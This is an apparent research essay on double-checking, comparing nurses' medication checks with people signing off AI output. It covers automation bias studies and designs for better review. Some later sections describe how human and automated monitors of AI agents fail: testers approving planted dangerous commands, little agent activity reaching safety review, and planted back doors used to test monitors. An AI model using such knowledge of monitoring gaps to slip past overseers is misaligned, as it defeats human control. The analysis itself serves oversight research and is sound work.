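| Macquarie University | Over 1,200 doses that need a check | 133 hours | A$2.7 million |
| Fylan and colleagues | Not given | 133 hours | £1.3 million |
| Westbrook, 2026 | Over 3,000 doses in all | About 300 hours | A$4.5 million |

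Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* gives the original figures, which are consistent. At 6.4 minutes per check, 133 hours a day is about 1,250 checks. Since 69% of doses needed a check, the hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day. The checks cost roughly A$55 an hour. The British figure appears to be the same sum in pounds.

Westbrook cites the same study for the higher figures but starts from more than 3,000 doses a day, two-thirds more than the original. If 69% of 3,000 doses needed a 6.4-minute check, the checks would take second nurses about 222 hours a day, which at A$55 an hour comes to about A$4.5 million a year. The higher dose count therefore explains the higher cost, but not the 300 hours, which would cost about A$6 million a year at that wage. The 300 hours would be right if all 3,000 doses had a six-minute check. Westbrook doesn't explain the new dose count,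 so A$2.7 million is the safer figure for the hospital the team observed.

National estimates are less reliable. Westbrook puts the cost across Australia at about A$5 million a day, equivalent to some 400 hospitals each spending A$4.5 million a year. If the estimate scales up from a children's hospital that double-checked most medicines, it is probably too high. For the British health service, ISRCTN gives a range of £412 million to £1.28 billion a year. That is about 140 million to 450 million checks a year at the Sydney cost of just under £3 each. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has a good count of how many double checks British nurses do.

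The Michigan figures are easier to trust because they come from one unit and are roughly consistent. The study averaged about 31 doses a day, so saving nearly eight minutes on each would free four hours of nursing time a day. The team estimated five hours a day for a half-full unit.

Hospitals would not save these sums in cash, because they would still pay the same nurses. The benefit depends on what nurses do with the time they save. In SAM-I, nurses will therefore report, before and after the change, which tasks they left undone on their last shift.

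### Who should decide when a second nurse checks

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one, and has formed a coalition of children's hospitals, clinicians, policymakers and consumers to bring this about. Westbrook argues that patients wait longer for pain relief and antibiotics while their nurse looks for a colleague, and also points out that hospitals introduced the practice when nurses had much less formal education and no barcode scanners or electronic records.

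ISMP would keep compulsory checks for a few tasks and medicines. Its candidates include intravenous insulin, heparin and chemotherapy, opioids given into a vein or around the spinal cord, and the programming of infusion pumps. But it opposes double-checking every high-alert medication or every child's dose, and argues that a few well-placed checks work better than many. ISMP and Westbrook would therefore both end most of the checks that the Sydney hospital required, though they disagree about the few doses where a mistake could kill.

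For those doses, the case for a rule is that nurses won't ask for help with an error they haven't noticed. The case against it is that nurses must check a great many correct doses to find one dangerous error. How many depends on the drug and on how well the second nurse checks:

| Doses with a serious error | Share the second nurse catches | Checks per serious error caught | Nursing time |
|---|---|---|---|
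| 1 in 1,000 | One in three | 3,000 | 320 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 20 | 20,000 | About 2,100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in three | 300,000 | 32,000 hours |

At the Sydney wage, preventing one serious overdose costs about A$18,000 in the first row and A$1.8 million in the last. Many hospitals would pay the first amount, but few would pay the second. These rates are illustrative, but they show that ISMP's position depends on hospitals choosing the right drugs and getting nurses to check properly. The 2026 trial supports a catch rate of about one in three errors for nurses who check separately in a simulation. If nurses on a ward check together and catch far fewer, the case for a rule is much weaker, even for heparin.

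An example from ISMP shows how badly hospitals can place their checks. The dose of many chemotherapy drugs depends on the patient's body surface area. A hospital reviewing its procedures might find that a nurse recalculates this figure after the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated or confirmed it, but that nobody checks whether the patient is due the drug on that day of the treatment cycle. ISMP would drop the nurse's calculation and have somebody check the day, preferably in the pharmacy.

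A second person's check is also more useful where no machine compares the drug with the order. Patient Safety Solutions describes a fatal accident at Vanderbilt, an American medical centre, where a nurse gave a patient a paralysing drug by mistake in an area without barcode scanning. But scanning can't detect a wrong order. In another case, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the scanner confirmed the dose as correct. The nurse gave it, then began to doubt it, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose. No rule had prompted her to reconsider, which supports Westbrook's trust in nurses' judgement, but she did so only after the injection.

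Neither attempt to remove double checks will show the effect of removing them for chemotherapy. The Michigan unit kept its existing procedure for those drugs, and SAM-I excludes cancer wards because they have their own rules for handling medicines.

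## Experiments in which people check AI-generated work

A person who signs off an AI system's work usually sees the system's answer before forming their own, much like a second nurse who hears "5 units" before opening the order. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

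Automation bias overlaps with priming, since a doctor who has read an AI's diagnosis may notice mainly the symptoms that fit it. But a doctor can also examine the evidence properly, reach a different answer and still defer to the AI because it is usually right, which is closer to how a junior nurse defers to a senior one.

If an AI is right 90% of the time and its reviewer, working alone, is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who copies every answer becomes more accurate overall but catches none of the AI's errors. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show how well people check the AI's work. To measure that, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong and find out how people do on similar cases without it.

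### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?*, from the Berlin group, reports the closest test of social loafing with a machine partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to search pictures of 320 circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with defects marked in red. The researchers had staged the robot's inspection and chosen which defects to mark.

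The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 boards, which contained 72 defects. In the last 80 boards, it left five of 24 defects unmarked. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The miss rate was about 34% with the robot and 15% without it. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the evidence is weaker than the published value suggests.

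Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, took equally long, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues therefore suspect that the students with a robot paid less attention to what they saw.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Students working alone had been finding about 19 defects in every 80 boards, whereas those with the robot had seen 240 boards with no unmarked defects. The students with the robot may have stopped expecting one, which is different from leaving the work to a partner. A group working alone on boards with equally few defects would have helped separate the two explanations. The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so it can't show whether people relax more with a machine than with a colleague.

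Even so, the robot and a student together found about 98% of all the defects, compared with 80% for a student alone. Reduced attention made students miss roughly one more defect each, but the robot's marks added far more than that to the total found.

### Pharmacists checking pills with AI advice

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested thirty American pharmacists on a simulated version of their ordinary work. Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled medicine bottles with pictures of the correct pill, with advice from an image-recognition model for half of the photographs. Fifteen pharmacists saw only whether the pill's features matched, and the other fifteen also saw a chart of how certain the model was.

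In the experiment reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), each set of 100 bottles with AI advice included 24 that held the wrong pill. The model approved two of these and rejected 16 of the 76 correct bottles. These were the model's own mistakes, but the researchers chose pictures that it got wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 98% to 79%. The advice appeared on the same screen as the photographs, and eye-tracking data show that pharmacists looked first at the model's list of matching features about 42% of the time.

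| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | AI, match only | AI, match and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the model's certainty protects pharmacists from approving a wrong pill. They had little data for this, because each group made only 30 decisions about wrong pills that the AI had approved. One group got 25 right (83.3%) and the other 23 (76.7%). Together, the pharmacists caught 80% of these pills, about the same as without AI. This shows no sign of automation bias, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. The bottles without AI advice also held different medicines, which may have been easier or harder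 to check.

False alarms clearly misled the pharmacists, a result based on 240 decisions in each group. Rejecting a correct bottle wastes time but doesn't give anyone the wrong medicine.

Pharmacists also ignored correct warnings. Those who saw only the match approved about 27 wrong bottles that the AI had rejected, compared with seven that it had approved. They caught about 91% of wrong pills, slightly fewer than the 92% the AI flagged. If they had rejected every bottle that either they or the AI thought was wrong, they would have caught about 98%. They had some reason to be sceptical, because 16 of the AI's 38 rejections were mistaken. A model with 98% accuracy would give fewer false alarms, so pharmacists might trust its warnings more, but they might also trust its approvals more.

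Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for longer when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). This is limited reassurance, because 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations in each set were false alarms, and a red cross on the screen naturally prompts a second look at the pill. The mistake that could harm a patient is a row of green ticks on the wrong bottle, which does not prompt a second look.

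### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias appears more clearly in experiments on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

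Physicians who received sound advice named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those who received some flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The 76.1% covers both the cases with flawed advice and those with sound advice. If the cases with flawed advice account for the whole gap, physicians got only about 62% of them right, or about 54% using the adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

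The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. The sound advice may have raised the other group's score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice helped a great deal.

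*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
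|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The pharmacists were much harder to mislead, probably because they could settle any doubt by comparing two pictures. Radiologists grading a mammogram have to use judgement, because no reference image gives the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The pharmacists had also seen the AI make many obvious mistakes, whereas the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct.

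The mammogram suggestions did not come from a real AI, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o. The age of these systems matters less than it would in a test of AI's abilities, because the researchers chose the errors and measured whether people noticed them. But a newer model's mistakes may be rarer and more plausible than planted ones, and both would make them harder to catch.

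An early randomised trial found no significant improvement in diagnosis when physicians had access to GPT-4. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials, notes that the collaborative arrangement in the 2026 trial wasn't clearly better than the AI working alone. This could happen if physicians only passed on the AI's answers, or if they corrected some of its errors but rejected some of its good advice.

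### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by recording what people think before they see the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, and could change their own answers. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers.

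CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| When CORA was wrong | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Physician was right and stayed right | 31 |
| Physician was right but switched to a wrong answer | 17 |
| Physician was already wrong and stayed wrong | 44 |

Physicians ended with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong. The totals from the 2026 nurse trial could not separate carelessness from shared blind spots, but the physicians' first answers partly can. In 17 of the 61 failures, the physician gave up a correct answer, while in the other 44 the physician had got the question wrong before seeing anything from CORA.

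Physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong. On their first attempt, before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were wrong in 27% of the decisions where CORA was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. Automation bias therefore can't explain the difference. The estimate is rough because several physicians answered the same questions, and the 92 decisions probably involved only about 40 questions.

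An experiment with pharmacists suggests the same thing. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists check pictures of pills with much the same AI model that Lester and colleagues used. In one condition, pharmacists decided first and saw the AI's judgment only if it differed from theirs. The study was about trust, but its counts also show how accurate those first decisions were. Pharmacists accepted 95 of the 1,045 wrong pills that the AI would have rejected (9%), and apparently 22 of the 90 that it would have approved (24%).

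The second figure needs some caution because the published counts for the AI's two kinds of mistake seem to have swapped labels. They show far more false approvals than false alarms, but the experiment was designed to have the reverse. With the labels corrected, pharmacists were more than twice as likely to miss a wrong pill if the AI would have missed it too. This makes sense because 93% of the AI's mistakes involved pills of the same colour and shape, which are a source of exogenous error for both people and software.

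Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept a correct answer in 8 of 23. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians already half-persuaded by CORA's answer might have judged its sources more generously. But a reviewer who checks an AI's answer only against sources the AI chose is not checking independently.

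Physicians made more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, and gave up 17 correct answers of their own. As a result, 82.6% of their final answers were correct, compared with 87.5% of CORA's. However, a physician who ignores good advice is no worse off than without AI, while one who gives up a correct answer has made an error that the AI caused.

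CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind today's best. The same system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly with GPT-5, which is also no longer current. A stronger model would leave physicians fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors might be mostly on questions that physicians also find hard.

Whether people should answer before seeing the AI's answer is still unsettled. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they made their own judgement before getting the AI's advice. They cite another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, because those who had already committed to an answer rarely changed it. Answering first may protect people from automation bias but also make them less willing to change their minds. If so, it would help most where the AI is often wrong and the reviewer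 is good, and could do harm where the AI is better than the reviewer.

### Where review worked better

In a randomised crossover trial of an AI model that interprets lung tissue, pathologists seem to have resisted most of the model's wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations (0.2% of the total) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

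Like the pharmacies' accuracy rates, the 0.2% looks good partly because there were few errors. The 12 harmful adoptions are 10% of the model's 120 errors. That is still a good result, though the other 108 errors may include cases the pathologists would have got wrong anyway.

Human review also cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. Doctors who remember what they said can check the text against a memory that the software hasn't influenced. Newer systems summarize whole consultations from audio, and their omissions may be especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one of these drafts.

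People can be fairly good at finding errors in a finished text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises an experiment in which researchers put errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists found 80.0%. GPT-4, now an old model, found 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds. Errors were frequent, as in the simulations with nurses, so people would probably find a smaller share in daily work.

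*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real hospital pilots used few AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they used. Researchers often measured how many characters the clinicians changed. Heavy editing doesn't show that the errors are gone, because a clinician can shorten a draft and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place.

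Planting errors can test whether reviewers catch them, and may also train people to look for them. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study of 2,636 sessions in a programming course, where the AI assistant sometimes inserted small, realistic bugs into the code it wrote for students and then gave them feedback. The researchers wanted students to routinely inspect and test AI-written code. Planting bugs also makes errors less rare and lets reviewers see how well they are checking.

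## What carries over from two nurses to a person and an AI system

A person and an AI system can divide work and checking in three ways, each with its own counterpart in a hospital:

| Arrangement | Hospital counterpart | What happened in hospitals or simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person signs off | The person is a primed second checker | Required checks, nearly all primed, showed no clear benefit on the Sydney wards |
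| A person does the work and the AI checks it afterwards | The person is a first checker | Early-career nurses found fewer errors when a colleague would check after them |
| Both work separately and a third step compares the results | An independent double check | Experienced nurses missed about half as many errors in pairs as alone, but early-career nurses missed no fewer |

### When the AI drafts and a person signs off

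A person reviewing an AI's draft only partly resembles a primed second checker. A second nurse often handles a dose that a colleague has already checked, but an AI's draft may still contain all of its errors, so its reviewer is more like a pharmacist inspecting a technician's work. Pharmacists caught 79% of errors, so the 34% estimated for second nurses may understate how many errors human sign-off would catch.

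Suppose an AI system errs in 4% of 10,000 items, and the reviewer corrects every error found and raises no false alarms:

| | Unprimed reviewer | Primed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 400 | 400 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that slip through | 120 | 240 |
| Items approved unchanged | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Items correct after review | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Priming doubles the number of missed errors but hardly changes the last two rows, which are the figures an organisation is most likely to have. A more accurate AI can also make poor reviewing harder to notice. If the system erred in only 2% of items, a primed reviewer would miss 120 errors, as many as the unprimed reviewer in the table.

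The figure to measure is therefore the share of the system's own errors that reviewers catch with their usual volume, deadlines and screen layout. An organisation can estimate it much as Cina's team did in the pharmacy, by counting the errors reviewers catch and having someone else recheck a random sample of what they approved. In this example, rechecking 2,000 approved items would uncover about 49 errors if the reviewer was primed and 25 if not.

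The 70% and 40% are illustrative, and real catch rates can be much lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands proposed by a coding assistant. Researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing this kind of approval with an automated classifier.

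### When a person works and the AI checks afterwards

The 2026 nurse trial suggests that people will relax if they know an AI will check their work, but a large field study found the opposite. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, randomly gave about half of its clinicians a tool that reviewed their notes during a visit and showed a red alert for serious problems. For the other clinicians, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. The share of visits in which the tool's first review was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others.

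The likely reason is that the clinicians learned from the alerts, which showed them within seconds what they had missed. A nurse rarely hears about an error she missed as first checker. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Physicians who reviewed visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it, but part of that reduction came from mistakes that clinicians corrected after an alert. The study lasted less than three months, which gave people little time to become complacent. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis.

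The person's answer can also prime the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. When it received those answers with the case, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI systems that grade other work. These systems corrected 22% of a set of errors when they saw no earlier verdict, but 11% when they saw one along with other background details. The remedy is to withhold the person's answer from the AI.

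### When both work separately

Breast screening is the closest match to an independent double check, because many countries already have two radiologists read each scan and a panel settle disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second radiologist with an AI for 115,973 British women. The human and AI together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. Total reading time fell by about a third, although the panel had 60% more readings to do. No real panel judged the new disagreements, and one might have dismissed some of the cancers that only the AI had flagged.

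The third step matters as much as the separation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge from witness testimony how likely defendants were to be guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But after the 74 people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answers, only 43% were still right. Ten had adopted the AI's answer and 32 had chosen "medium". Letting the same person settle the disagreement lost most of the benefit of judging first.

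Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose sending such disagreements to an independent second clinician. Before adopting an AI, they say, hospitals should test for shared errors by recording the conclusions that unaided clinicians and the AI each reach on the same cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of all cases, but in 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

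This audit would need many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as would be expected if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, even an AI and a clinician whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure in a hospital.

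### How far the analogy holds

Unlike a nurse, software does not tire. In Anthropic's test, the automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Software also has no senior colleagues to fear, but the GPT-4 system that repeated physicians' diagnoses behaved somewhat like a junior colleague deferring to a senior one.

An AI reviewer can also check less when it has reason to trust the work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI check another's briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. This is easier to prevent in software than on a ward, because a developer can withhold a drafter's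 reputation from an AI reviewer, while a nurse already knows her colleagues.

People and AI systems may make many of the same errors, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that their errors should differ because they learn from different data in different ways. Pharmacists and physicians tended to miss the same cases as the AI even before they saw its answer. Anthropic's testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Adding a person's review to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

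In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. After adjustment for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Readers corrected an AI error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the marks came from an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. This suggests that people defer less to a machine than to a colleague, but the AI's errors may have been easier to recognise. Most of the corrections were of false alarms, including many on harmless calcium deposits.

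A blinded second run of an AI costs little but may not find much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that a model reviewing work in a fresh session did not do significantly better than one that could still see the original conversation. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review raised false positives by 62%. Using different models seems to help more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms. This advantage may shrink as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

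The analogy is stronger on the human side, because AI output strongly primes people. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 1% only to 7%. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and relied on the AI more under time pressure. In German breast screening, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that an AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the tagged scans were probably easier.

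An AI system can produce far more work than people can check, which makes sign-off harder than double-checking on a ward. This is one reason why *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers AI systems a poor match for human employees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a backlog makes each minute of attention more valuable, so reviewers pass more drafts without examining them. More accurate reviewing may not compensate for the extra volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still approves 50% more harmful ones.

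Like a nurse's signature, a sign-off records that a review took place but not how well the reviewer did it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies also record which defects people found in AI-generated work, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review or later. These records would help show what reviewers miss, although they would leave out defects that nobody discovers.

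The hospital percentages depend on the errors, the checkers and the task, so they should not be applied to AI. The reasons people miss errors carry over much better, and they suggest four ways to improve sign-off.

### Designing a better sign-off

| Design choice | Evidence from people checking people | Evidence from people working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the other's answer | Second checkers who could not see the first's verdicts did not loaf | Helps when the AI is wrong, but can hurt when it is right |
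| Give each reviewer individual feedback | Restored effort in the Berlin experiments | Tested only together with other changes |
| Plant errors | Widely used to measure detection | Also used to measure detection, with little evidence that it improves attention |
| Make fewer, better-chosen reviews | Recommended, but hardly tested | Simulated in breast screening |

People who judge before seeing an AI's answer can benefit less from it when it is correct. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 63% of those who saw the AI's assessment first were right in both cases where it was correct, against 35% of those who judged first. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also chose better final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's answer first, though overall scores did not differ significantly. People who judge first can still make good use of advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted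 Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who had already made a diagnosis accepted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. They corrected 384 errors and gave up 46 correct diagnoses.

If the reviewer makes their own judgement before seeing the AI's draft, much of the work is also done twice, which defeats the purpose of having an AI draft it. An organisation could reserve this kind of review for the most dangerous items and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes.

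The only controlled evidence on **individual feedback** comes from people who shared a task with another person. Penda told clinicians how often they left the AI's red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but Penda had also introduced coaching and made the software faster. That feedback encouraged clinicians to act on the AI's advice, whereas a reviewer of AI drafts needs to know how many of the AI's errors she caught and missed.

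**Planted errors** can supply that information. Airports already insert images of fake threats into baggage scans so that screeners see threats more often, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws in AI agents' work, such as a back door hidden in code, and counting how many get past both AI monitors and people. The organisation must then remove any flaw the reviewers miss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that such tests measure detection only of the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, so a test with only wrong numbers would have made the systems look better than they were.

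Fewer reviews would give people more time for each one. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant reject 3% of its requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently do more than click through them. In the German screening programme, researchers calculated that if radiologists had not read the 57% of scans that the AI tagged as normal, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers and recalled 15% fewer women than it did without AI.

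The benefit depends on choosing the right items. In the worked example, a primed reviewer who looks at all 10,000 items catches 160 errors. Suppose that reviewing only 3,000 items leaves enough time to judge each one first, and that the reviewer then catches 70% of the errors among them. If those 3,000 contain 60% of all the errors, the reviewer catches 168, slightly more than by reviewing everything. If the 3,000 are chosen at random, the reviewer catches only about 84.

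Some work may not need review at all. Lijo calculates that if an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if caught, and ten hours to fix if missed, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. But showing with 95% confidence that an AI is that reliable would take 352 consecutive error-free drafts, all carefully checked. For an error that could kill someone, the threshold would be far lower, so far more drafts would be needed.
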